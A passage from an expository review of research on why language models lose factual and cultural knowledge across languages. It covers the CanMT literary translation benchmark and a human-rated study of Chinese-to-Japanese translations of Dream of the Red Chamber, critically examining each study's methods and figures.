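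For facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world, the rate was 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for general facts. The median Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English text, and the median general subject 196,000 times. The model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing among five options would give. The 25.0% is therefore based on about 24 facts, many probably lucky guesses. These results show that the model had learned very little about Iran from the English text, so there was hardly anything to transfer.

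### Noisy answers and missing knowledge

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that in leading models, knowledge usually does reach the target language, but the model is less certain of it there. One of the paper's questions, originally in Hindi, asks when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew.

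Repeating the question can show what kind of error this is. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Here are two invented sets of Hebrew answers:

| Type of error | Five answers | Average | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly variance | 1962, 1987, 1992, 1997, 2022 | 1992 | 0 | 370 |
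| Mostly bias | 1948, 1949, 1950, 1951, 1952 | 1950 | −42 | 2 |

The average squared error equals bias² + variance, so it is 370 in the first row and 42² + 2 = 1,766 in the second. Averaging the answers removes most of the error in the first row but almost none in the second. For answers that aren't numbers, a majority vote has the same effect.

Piratla and colleagues describe noise as flattening the model's preferences. A model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If switching language halves every score, the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The same answer is still the most likely, but the model now gives a different one more than a third of the time. The drop is smaller for facts the model is more confident about. With a top score of 8 instead of 3, the top answer's probability falls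 only from 99.9% to 95%. Under bias, by contrast, a different answer becomes the most likely.

To test this, Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. One set of questions, ECLeKTic, came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. The other was a version of MMLU with answer options in a mixture of languages. As more answers were combined, the answers in the two languages moved steadily closer together, whereas errors that were mostly bias should have driven them apart. The researchers estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the MMLU ones.

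Those percentages are shares of all questions, including the many with no gap to explain, so they don't mean that noise causes 90% or 95% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 59.9% of ECLeKTic questions right in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages. The remaining 10% of questions could contain almost all of that 11-point gap. Questions with a year as the answer are better evidence, because marking them is simple. After combining ten answers, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But these questions make up only 18% of ECLeKTic, and a real difference is easier to miss in a small sample.

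Names account for much of the lost accuracy. Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of it when the researchers kept names in their original language in translated questions. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt also helped all five models overall, raising GPT-5's score for answering correctly in both languages from 50.9 to 54.8. But the added translations were unreliable for languages with less text. For questions translated between Hebrew and Indonesian, GPT-5's score fell from 46.6 to 31.0. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages that are well represented in training.

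### What noise would mean for translation

If the same account holds for translation, a model that sometimes mistranslates a pipa as a banjo would still write "pipa" more often than any other instrument. Translating the sentence ten times and keeping the most common choice would then correct the error. This method would fail if the model wrote "banjo" nine times out of ten, because the most common choice would be wrong.

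Turning off a model's randomness wouldn't solve the problem. With randomness set to zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, while at the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7. A translation system set to zero could therefore repeat one wrong rendering throughout a book even if its likely answers centred on the right one, and a tester who ran it once couldn't detect the discrepancy.

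Noise in individual answers can also produce translation bias. If a model is less certain in Hebrew than in French, it will make more errors in Hebrew on every run of the test, even if the specific errors differ. More training text about the culture should help with missing knowledge, whereas repeated sampling should help with noise and requires only computing time.

A source text in the local language may help a model recall local facts partly because it gives names in the local script. A model translating a Hindi article receives the name Kreeda Bharti in Hindi script, which is close to the condition in which the Gemini models recovered most of their accuracy. Piratla and colleagues tested only question answering, so the effect on translation is a prediction.

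### How alignment changes local answers

Alignment, a common remedy for gaps between languages, pushes a model to represent the same content in the same way in every language. This suits facts that are the same everywhere, such as the percentage of water in the human body. But Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* that some answers ought to differ between languages, such as the number to call in an emergency.

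One study tested Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. It measured transfer as the change in the model's Global MMLU score after alignment. To test for local answers, it used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, and removed the country names so that the model had to infer the country from the language of the question. A fall in the BLEnD score counted as cultural erasure.

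Among the alignment methods, MIST trains the model on instructions and answers translated from English. CLO also rewards it for answering in the language of the question. MidAlign directly rewards the model for having similar internal representations of a sentence and its translation. The table gives average accuracy over the six languages.

| Version of the model | Global MMLU | BLEnD without the country |
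|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| MIST | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| CLO | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| MidAlign | 61.2% | 45.0% |
| Unaligned, with surgical steering | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| CLO, with surgical steering | 61.0% | 50.9% |

All three training methods improved transfer and lowered the local score. Aligned models chose American or British answer options more often than the original model did, even though the questions were in another language.

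Surgical steering, the researchers' own method, changes the model's internal state while it answers and requires no further training. It adds one vector (a list of numbers) at layer 20 of 48 to push the state towards English, and another at layer 28 to push it towards local answers. The researchers computed the local vector from the average difference between internal states for questions with and without the country's name. This vector produced nearly all of the improvement on local questions. Used alone at layer 28, it raised the unaligned model's BLEnD score to 55.3%.

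Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model, and alignment had mainly made it harder to reach. Steering brought the CLO version only to 50.9%. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment permanently destroys some cultural knowledge, but that doesn't follow, since another method might recover the rest.

"Erasure" may also be too strong a word because of how the tests are scored. When BLEnD questions don't name a country, they test which country the model assumes as well as what it knows. The answer key used Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic, so an answer that is right only for Mexico or Egypt would be marked wrong. Some of the 7-point fall in the Arabic score under CLO could therefore come from the model assuming a different Arab country. The transfer score has a similar flaw. Some Global MMLU questions depend on knowledge of American or European culture, so a model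 that leans further towards America might gain points on these too.

Translation may be less affected than these questions are, because a source text usually makes clear which country it is about. The risk is greater when the text doesn't, for example when a letter mentions only "the national holiday".

### Do models work in English internally?

Steering a model towards English makes sense only if its shared internal space is already biased towards English. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from the logit lens, a method that passes the model's state at a middle layer directly to the final step, where the model normally chooses a word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* used it on Llama-3.1-70B as the model continued a French sentence about a boat. The middle layers produced "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. They did not produce English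 versions of small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

For Mandarin text, the share of words that appeared first in English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training. The researchers also added vectors to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. This steering is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it changes the output.

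The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states. The plain logit lens detected much more English than either a version adjusted for each layer or a method that matches each state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. However, the adjusted version may be biased towards the language of the final output.

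The bias towards English also varied by model. When translating between languages other than English, Llama-2-7B often gave the English word a high probability. Aya-23-8B did this less, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, did it least. The bias therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained, and the strongest models of late 2026 may have much less of it.

### What would separate the explanations

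Most of these explanations are compatible. Frequency affects whether and how firmly a model learns a fact. A weakly learnt fact should produce noisier answers in another language, which could by itself contribute to the positive KnowledgeGap that Zhang and colleagues found with exam questions. Alignment and a lean towards English affect which answer the model gives when it has learnt several and the question doesn't specify a culture.

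The main disagreement is over whether the right answer is still the most probable one when a model fails in the target language. Oji and colleagues took the most probable option as the model's answer, so random sampling could not have caused the errors, and the model still failed in Persian on 60% of the facts it got right in English. A rough correction for lucky guesses reduces this only to about 55%. These failures count as bias under Piratla and colleagues' definition.

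The difference could be due to size, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far more capable than a model with 572 million parameters. It could also be due to the training text. A fact with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi may still appear in Hebrew elsewhere on the web, and nobody deleted such pages from the leading models' training text. In that case, a leading model may have learnt the fact directly in Hebrew, but not very well.

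To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a large model whose training text is known and a fact that appears in that text in only one language. They could then ask the model about the fact many times in another language. If the right answer was the most common, the fact had transferred between languages and the errors were random. If no answer was clearly the most common, or the most common was an unrelated wrong one, the fact probably hadn't transferred. If the most common answer was an American or British equivalent, and naming the country corrected it, the cause would be a bias towards English. The same test would work for translation if the model translated one sentence about a pipa ten times.

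## Novels in twelve directions: knowing a term and failing to use it

CanMT, the benchmark that supplied the pipa and Cao Cao examples, includes a simpler test of this kind. Yuan and colleagues had models translate sentences from novels and separately asked some of the models to pick the right rendering of each culture-specific item. Comparing the results, they conclude that some bad translations come from models that have the knowledge but don't use it. The benchmark covers 12 translation directions, so it also shows how quality varies between them.

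### Choosing the sentences

Yao and colleagues had taken their sentences from Wikipedia, which is mostly factual prose. Yuan and colleagues wanted dialogue and narration as well, so they used classic novels with published translations. Their sources include *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and *The Great Gatsby* for English, *To Live* for Chinese, *Anna Karenina* for Russian, *The Old Capital* for Japanese and *Don Quixote* for Spanish. Eight of the 12 directions involve Chinese and six involve English. Russian is paired only with Chinese.

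Software matched each sentence with its published translation. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, listed the culture-specific items, and the researchers kept every item either model found. DeepSeek filtered this list. To avoid repetition, the researchers took at most five sentences per item, grouped them by similarity and picked a varied sample. Human annotators removed mismatched or badly translated pairs. This left 1,470 sentences, with 95 to 166 per direction.

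CanMT therefore contains only items that at least one of two models from 2024 identified as cultural. It leaves out any idiom that both models treated as an ordinary phrase, although failing to recognise an item is the first way a translation can go wrong.

Another drawback of well-known novels is that a model may remember the published translation. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) tested models on passages from 20 books in ten languages. The models could often identify the book or fill in a missing name, even in languages for which the researchers had commissioned new translations. Models may therefore score higher on CanMT than they would on a new novel. The effect could also differ by direction, since *Don Quixote* has far more English translations than *To Live* has Russian ones.

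### Five scores from a model judge

Each translation gets five scores from 1 to 7, and the overall score is their average:

- **Contextual accuracy:** whether the item has the meaning the author intended.
- **Cultural adaptation:** whether a target-language reader would understand the item without confusion or offence.
- **Functional equivalence:** whether the sentence has the same purpose, such as criticising someone or arousing pity.
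- **Fidelity:** whether the literal content has survived.
- **Naturalness:** whether the sentence reads as if someone had written it in the target language.

The first two scores concern only the item, and the other three concern the whole sentence. For contextual accuracy, a translation gets a 1 if it completely distorts the item, a 4 if it conveys the basic meaning with minor inaccuracies, and a 7 if it uses the accepted rendering or captures the item perfectly.

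The judge is GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which receives the source sentence, the translation and usually the reference translation. To check it, two professional bilingual annotators scored 100 translations in each direction. The table gives agreement as Kendall's tau.

| Score | Between the two humans | Judge and humans | Judge without reference, and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
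| Cultural adaptation | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Functional equivalence | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The judge appears to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but the comparison somewhat favors the judge. Before calculating the judge's agreement, the researchers dropped every translation on which the two humans' scores differed by more than two points. They also compared the judge with the average of the two human scores, which is steadier than either score alone.

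The judge isn't fully consistent with itself either. When it scored about 1,400 translations a second time, the tau between its old and new scores was only 0.56 to 0.64. Grok-4.1 agreed with the original scores almost as well (0.54 to 0.58), and DeepSeek-V3.2 less well (0.38 to 0.49). Such figures are normal for literary translation. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports values of 0.36 to 0.62 between four other model judges, including Claude Opus 4.5. Averaging over 100 sentences cancels much of this noise, but the score for a single sentence is not very reliable.

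### What a reference translation adds

Yuan and colleagues call reference translations indispensable for the judge. In one of their examples, a translation changed the Chinese distance *li* to miles, and the judge gave it 6 for fidelity without the reference and 3 with it. In another, the translator replaced a Chinese image of a slow bird, which expresses humility, with the English "early bird". The judge gave this full marks for cultural adaptation but lowered the score to 4 when the reference showed what had been lost.

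The average improvement is much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.05 in tau. The naturalness prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the reference. If that is the prompt the researchers used, the 0.02 gain for naturalness is noise, and the other gains are not much larger. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that adding a reference had only small and inconsistent effects on a stronger judge, Gemini-3-Flash, which scored translations written for particular audiences. A judge that already knows what a *li* is presumably needs a reference less.

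A reference can also make the judge favor one translator's strategy. In a third example, the translation kept *jin*, a Chinese unit of weight. The judge gave it 2 for contextual accuracy and suggested kilograms, perhaps because its instructions allow at most 2 for an item left untranslated. When given the reference, which also kept *jin*, it raised the score to 6. The 6 is probably the better score, but the judge might have kept the 2 if the reference had used kilograms. The same problem would arise with "pipa."

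### Small models vary most between directions

The models date from 2022 to late 2025, so none is among the strongest of late 2026. Grok-4.1 had the highest average over all directions (5.18), followed by GPT-4 (5.14) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (5.08). These differences are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-4 led the newer GPT-4o by 0.18, but the lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with randomness set to zero.

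Size made a clearer difference, especially in the weaker directions. The table shows this for the Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Chinese to English | Chinese to Russian | Best minus worst of all 12 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 3.30 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.26 | 3.66 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.22 | 4.05 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.37 | 4.70 | 0.70 |

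The largest model did worst on Japanese to English (4.67), narrowly behind Chinese to Russian. The spread across directions was 0.44 for Grok-4.1 and 0.73 for GPT-4, so it doesn't keep shrinking as the average rises.

One row of this table doesn't show that Russian is harder than English, because each direction has its own sentences. Even the two directions from Chinese use different selections. The *Don Quixote* sentences are about twice as long as the Chinese ones, and the judge may be stricter in some languages than in others. With only one or two novels for each language, a difference between Spanish and Russian may come from how Cervantes and Tolstoy wrote. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and AI translations of 15 recent novels, and their preferences varied mostly by book, not by source language.

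Comparing two systems in the same direction is safer because both translate the same sentences. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds 0.40 points from Chinese to English and 1.40 from Chinese to Russian. The small model is therefore particularly weak in Russian, but not necessarily because it lacks cultural knowledge. Its naturalness score in Russian is 3.09, compared with 4.44 for the large model, so the weakness looks largely like poor general proficiency in Russian. Zhang and colleagues used exam questions to measure and subtract such a proficiency gap, but CanMT has no culture-free sentences for doing the same.

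Youdao Translate, a Chinese commercial service, is even more uneven. It beats Google Translate from Japanese to Chinese (4.67 to 4.02) and slightly in both directions between Chinese and English. The two are about level from Chinese to Japanese. Google leads in the other eight directions, by as much as 1.26 points from Chinese to Spanish and from Russian to Chinese. A test of Chinese and English alone would have ranked Youdao above Google, though its average over all 12 directions is half a point lower.

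### Place names are easier than sayings

Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the items into five categories based on Newmark's. They then averaged the scores of sentences whose items all belonged to one category.

| Category | Contextual accuracy | Cultural adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Geography and ecology | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 4.85 |
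| Social culture and customs | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Language symbols (idioms, proverbs, allusions, wordplay) | 4.39 | 4.73 |

This order makes sense because a river usually has one established name in each language, whereas an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its words. In one Chinese sentence, the narrator says that, according to his father, he has been "beyond cure", meaning hopeless, since childhood. The machine translation, "I was raised without medicine, my mother said," takes the idiom literally and turns the father into a mother.

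The paper's example of success is less convincing. A man taken far from home says that his hopes of escape died once he had crossed the Yangtze. The translation has "my heart died", which means something different, but the paper presents the sentence as a success because "Yangtze River" is correct. A sentence can therefore get high marks on both item scores and still mislead the reader.

### Neither strategy nor reasoning changes much

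The researchers also asked 12 model versions for semantic translations, which stay close to the source, and communicative ones, which put the target reader first. They converted the translations into vectors to measure their similarity. When given no instruction about strategy, most models produced translations closer to their semantic version.

Asking for a communicative translation generally made the text more natural and less faithful. GPT-4o gained 0.33 points for naturalness and lost 0.16 for fidelity. DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse on all five scores, including naturalness. Scores for cultural adaptation hardly changed in any model (between −0.10 and +0.09), even though the prompt asked for culturally appropriate wording. The models' lean towards semantic translation therefore doesn't seem to limit their handling of cultural items. Telling a model to adapt "beyond cure" for English readers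 won't help if it takes the phrase literally.

Letting models reason before translating raised their average scores slightly, by 0.09 to 0.18 points, across four Qwen3 models and Seed-X, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Fidelity improved most and naturalness least. However, scores on COMET, an automatic metric that uses a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, fell slightly for all five models. The paper doesn't resolve this conflict between the two measures.

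### Asking the model about the item

To find out what a model knows about an item, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a multiple-choice question about how to translate it in context. The right answer had to match the reference translation, and the three wrong answers had to look similar but mean something clearly different.

Seven open models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and the four Qwen2.5 models. The researchers then separated each model's translations of sentences for which it had answered every question correctly from the rest. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy in the first group and 4.52 in the second. All seven models averaged higher in the first group, by 0.53 to 0.78 points.

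But a correct answer did not guarantee a good translation. Some translations in the first group scored below 4. The paper calls their share "non-negligible", without giving a number in the text, and uses it as its evidence for a knowledge-application gap.

In the paper's example, a Chinese speaker says that women all have one *xinyan*, and that nobody can change a woman's mind once she has decided. *Xinyan* literally means "heart-eye" and refers to a person's mind or disposition. Having only one means being single-minded. In a multiple-choice question, the model correctly chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but its translation began "Women are all heart-eyed".

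### Are the unknown items simply harder?

Part of the difference between the two groups must come from the items themselves. A model is likely to answer a question about the Yangtze and translate the name correctly, and to fail at both with an obscure proverb. Geography items score 0.64 points higher in contextual accuracy than language symbols, about the same as the difference attributed to knowledge. If the first group had more place names and the second more proverbs, some of the difference would appear even if answering the question had nothing to do with translating well.

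The second group also tends to contain sentences with more items, which are probably harder to translate. In most of the directions, the average sentence contains more than one item, and a single wrong answer puts it in the second group. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a sentence with one item has an 80% chance of being in the first group, but one with three items has only a 51% chance (0.8³).

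Comparing models of different sizes also suggests that multiple-choice accuracy explains only part of translation quality. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on sentences where it got at least one question wrong (4.52) than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did on sentences where it got every question right (4.37).

For each sentence, a fairer analysis would compare models of similar ability that answered its questions correctly with those that didn't. Yuan and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report one.

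### Choosing is easier than producing

The other half of the argument has a different weakness. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, as in the exam tests, so a model doesn't necessarily know every item it gets right. A model that knows 60 items out of 100 and guesses the other 40 gets about 10 of those right, so about one in seven of its 70 correct answers is a lucky guess.

The *xinyan* question is easier still. In the rest of the sentence, nobody can change the woman's mind, and only one of the four options fits that. A model could choose "stubbornness" without knowing what *xinyan* means, but the translation task does not supply that word.

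Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, measured how much difference answer options make. They tested models on words for relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, which often have separate terms where English has one. Hindi, for example, calls a father's elder brother *tau* and his younger brother *chacha*. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in the CanMT test, picked the right word from four options 78% of the time. When asked to write a birthday message or wedding invitation to the same relative, it used an accepted word only 24% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 91% and 36%.

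Some of that gap comes from script rather than kinship. Llama wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, so every one counted as wrong. In Hindi and Tamil, where it used the right script, the gap was 37 points and 21 points respectively. Pardasani and Singh interpret the result as a difference between test formats, not as proof that the model knows the words.

The same happens with questions that have little to do with language or customs. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 70% without them. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, researchers offered wrong answers that models had written freely as options beside the right answer. Reasoning models rejected their own earlier mistakes 71% to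 84% of the time. A model can therefore write a wrong answer and still recognise a better one when it is offered. Whether the model "knew" the better answer depends partly on how we define knowing, but a translator has to produce the right word without being shown it.

The probe and the judge also share a source of error, because both rely on the same reference translation. A model that happens to favour the published translator's choice gets credit in both tests, while one that prefers an equally good alternative may lose points in both. Because the judge is noisy, some apparent failures in the first group will be decent translations that it scored too low. These scoring errors affect failure counts more than comparisons of averages, because they don't cancel out in a count.

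### Do the failures repeat?

If a model knows the right translation of a term but doesn't always use it, another attempt at the same sentence should sometimes succeed. Piratla and colleagues found this pattern in answers to factual questions. In a similar test on translation, Yuan and colleagues took the lowest-scoring translations by five strong models (Grok-4.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1) and had the same model translate each sentence twice more.

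For contextual accuracy, 42% to 51% of these sentences scored 3 or lower all three times, as did 19% to 35% for cultural adaptation. The researchers stress the failures that persisted, which included misread culture-specific items, wrong units of measurement and invented content. But on each measure, about half or more of the sentences scored above 3 at least once. Choosing the best of several attempts might fix many of them, if there were a reliable way to tell which was best.

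The true share of persistent failures is probably higher than these figures. The judge's scores vary so much that an equally bad translation could easily get a 4 on one of three tries. Three attempts are also too few to show whether the model usually gets the item right.

### Explaining the item before translating

The most direct way to test whether a model fails to apply what it knows is to have it state that knowledge first and see whether the translation improves. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues tried this in two stages. The model first listed the culture-specific items in a sentence, explained them and suggested translations. It was then given these notes and the sentence to translate, with no outside information at either stage.

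The paper reports consistent improvements, but its results table is ambiguous. The caption describes a comparison with and without the two-stage method, but the column headings refer to results with and without knowledge, as in the multiple-choice analysis. The table below shows the contextual accuracy scores beside the earlier ones.

| Model | One stage: all questions right / not all right | Two-stage table: "with" / "without" knowledge |
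|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.01 / 3.23 | 4.01 / 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.37 / 3.74 | 4.53 / 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.77 / 4.13 | 5.01 / 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.89 / 4.36 | 5.21 / 4.49 |

The headings fit the numbers better than the caption does. If the caption were right, the method would add 0.7 to 0.8 points, far more than reasoning does, and the "without" column should be close to the models' ordinary averages. It is well below them. For Qwen2.5-32B, it shows 4.49, while the ordinary average is 4.73. If the headings are right, both columns come from the two-stage method, and the gain is the difference from the one-stage scores. That gain is zero for Llama-3-8B and rises to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-32B on sentences whose questions it had answered correctly. The Qwen models gain more on those sentences than on the others, as we would expect if there is a knowledge-application gap. However, cultural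 adaptation would then have fallen for Llama, which doesn't match the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

An earlier study from the same group in Harbin gives clearer evidence. In *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues looked for words that GPT-3.5 mistranslated even though it understood them when asked directly. Human evaluators checked 600 sentences translated between English and Chinese, Estonian or Icelandic, and found that these cases made up 16% to 32% of mistranslations, depending on the direction. The study covered difficult words in general, not only culture-specific ones.

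In their remedy, the model drafts a translation, picks out the words it may have got wrong, and explains each one in the target language. A separate program then discards explanations that don't seem to improve the translation, and the model revises its draft using the rest. This removed 80% to 88% of the errors on words the model understood. Only telling the model to translate step by step lowered the quality scores and made the translations wordy, so the benefit seems to come from explaining the difficult words rather than from extra text in general.

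GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models show a similar gap outside translation. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested models including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 on conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop. The user then asked a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. With two hints, the best model in each family could almost always name the country when asked, but it used the local unit of measurement less often. Neither task offered a list of options, so a multiple-choice format can't explain this gap.

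Telling the models to work out the user's background before they answered largely closed the gap, though less so for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Choosing Celsius for a French user is much simpler than translating *xinyan*, because the country determines the right unit. Even after explaining what an idiom means, a model still has to find a good English wording for it.

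## Dream of the Red Chamber: misreading a classical text between Chinese and Japanese

A translator can mistranslate an idiom by misunderstanding it, or by understanding it but wording it badly. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight models translate 500 passages of *Dream of the Red Chamber* from Chinese into Japanese and classified the errors by type. In most of the faulty translations, the model got the meaning wrong.

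### A hard book and two related scripts

Cao Xueqin wrote the novel in the mid-eighteenth century. Over 120 chapters, the members of a large, wealthy household quote old texts, make puns, perform rites and address each other by rank and kinship. The kinship terms alone are hard to translate. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a Chinese dataset with over 500 titles for relatives, compared with 24 in an English one. In one passage of the novel, a girl hears that her *jiujiu*, her mother's brother, has gone to observe a fast. The published Japanese translation calls him 伯父, which in Japanese means an elder brother of either parent but in Chinese means only a father's elder brother.

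Wang and Di chose Japanese partly because its readers share some of the novel's cultural background. The Chinese word *yinsi*, which means the authority that judges the dead, becomes "the court of King Yama" in Japanese, and readers need no explanation because both traditions have this judge. An English reader might think of Hades instead.

The shared script also causes errors that testing translation into English can't reveal. A Chinese word left in a Japanese translation can pass for Japanese, whereas it would be obvious in an English one. *Doppelganger-JC* (Kitamura, Huang and Aizawa, 2025) draws on a database of the 20,000 most common Japanese words. About 29% have the same written form and meaning in Chinese, and another 6% have the same form but differ at least partly in meaning. For example, 勉強 means "to study" in Japanese and "reluctant" in Chinese. Copying a word that exists in both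 languages is therefore right about five times out of six, so a model can easily learn to do it.

Kitamura and colleagues tested this with sentences containing such words and four possible translations of each. When the two meanings were unrelated, GPT-4.1 chose the right Japanese translation 86% of the time, compared with 95% for two Chinese students living in Japan. GPT-4.1's score may be slightly too high, because it also wrote the sentences and answer options, which native speakers then checked. Small open models did much worse, especially on words with the same part of speech in both languages, because the wrong word then fits the grammar and the sentence contains no sign of the mistake.

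### Passages, models and raters

Four Chinese graduate students each picked four passages per chapter from a bilingual edition with a Japanese translation by Ito Sohei. Four Japanese graduate students screened and revised the selection. The researchers then cut it to 100 passages in each of five categories: ecology, religion, material culture, language and society. Most passages are a sentence or less.

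The models all date from the first half of 2025. Sixteen people rated their translations: four students and four professors from each country, all specialists in the other country's literature or culture. Each rater saw 125 passages, with the eight machine translations and Ito's in random order and without names. Every translation therefore got four overall scores, one from each group. The raters also gave marks from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

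- **Content accuracy:** 5 means no noticeable deviation from the source, 3 means some deviations but an understandable main point, and 1 means that the core meaning is lost.
- **Language fluency:** whether the grammar, vocabulary and phrasing are good Japanese.
- **Cultural appropriateness:** whether the cultural meaning comes across to a Japanese reader.
- **Native readability:** whether the text sounds natural and is clear at first reading. Only the Japanese raters scored this.

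| Translation | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Cultural | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito (human) | 4.27 | 4.35 | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.74 | 3.72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.87 | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.66 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 3.63 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 3.65 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.63 | 3.31 |
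| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.57 | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.64 | 3.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.48 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 3.30 | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.40 |

Raters could probably recognize Ito's translation even with the names hidden, because it has explanatory notes in brackets and the student raters had already worked on the bilingual passages. The professors rated its readability 4.52, but the students rated it only 3.70, lower than some of the models. In interviews, students said they valued easy reading, while professors wanted language that suited an old novel.

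Ito's lead over the average model was about 0.5 points for material culture and ecology, 0.7 for language and 0.8 for society, which includes etiquette and forms of address. In CanMT's sentences from novels, idioms were also harder than place names.

Two model judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, also gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 5. Their instructions covered the same four dimensions, but they were not given Ito's version. Wang and Di treated the human scores as the standard from the start, because judging such translations depends on context and is partly subjective. The judges' rankings of the models agreed only weakly with the human ranking.

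### Most errors were misreadings

Each translation falls into one of five groups. Mistranslations get the meaning wrong, overtranslations add information, undertranslations copy source text into the output, and omissions leave out part of the source. The fifth group contains translations with no obvious error.

The three best models, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, avoided obvious errors in 55% to 58% of cases and mistranslated 25% to 36%. DeepSeek-R1 avoided obvious errors in only 33.8% and mistranslated 52.7%. Undertranslation stayed below 7% for every model, and omission was about 5% or less. When the models made an error, they usually wrote a complete Japanese sentence with a different meaning rather than skipping the difficult phrase, which suggests that they had misunderstood the Chinese.

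The error counts alone can't establish this, because none of the five groups covers clumsy Japanese. An accurate but awkward sentence would presumably count as having no obvious error. The definition of mistranslation also assumes that the model misunderstood, although a model can know a term and still fail to use it.

The scores provide separate evidence, strongest for o4-mini. Its fluency score is only 0.07 points below that of Ito, the human translator, but its accuracy score is 0.35 lower and its cultural score 0.54 lower. It writes Japanese almost as well as Ito but conveys less of what the Chinese means. DeepSeek-R1 trails Ito by 0.84 in accuracy and 0.71 in fluency, so its wording is weak too.

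The low rate of undertranslation may also be misleading. If a model copies a Chinese word that also exists in Japanese, a rater may not recognise it as copied and may call it a mistranslation or miss the error.

### Why reasoning models added more

DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first, overtranslated 2.7% of passages, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3 with reasoning and 8.1% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Wang and Di suggest that long reasoning encourages a model to over-explain cultural items or add irrelevant material. This is plausible, since a model that has just spelled out what a phrase means could easily carry some of the explanation into the translation. But they didn't test it, and elsewhere in the paper they list Gemini-2.5-Flash as a non-reasoning model.

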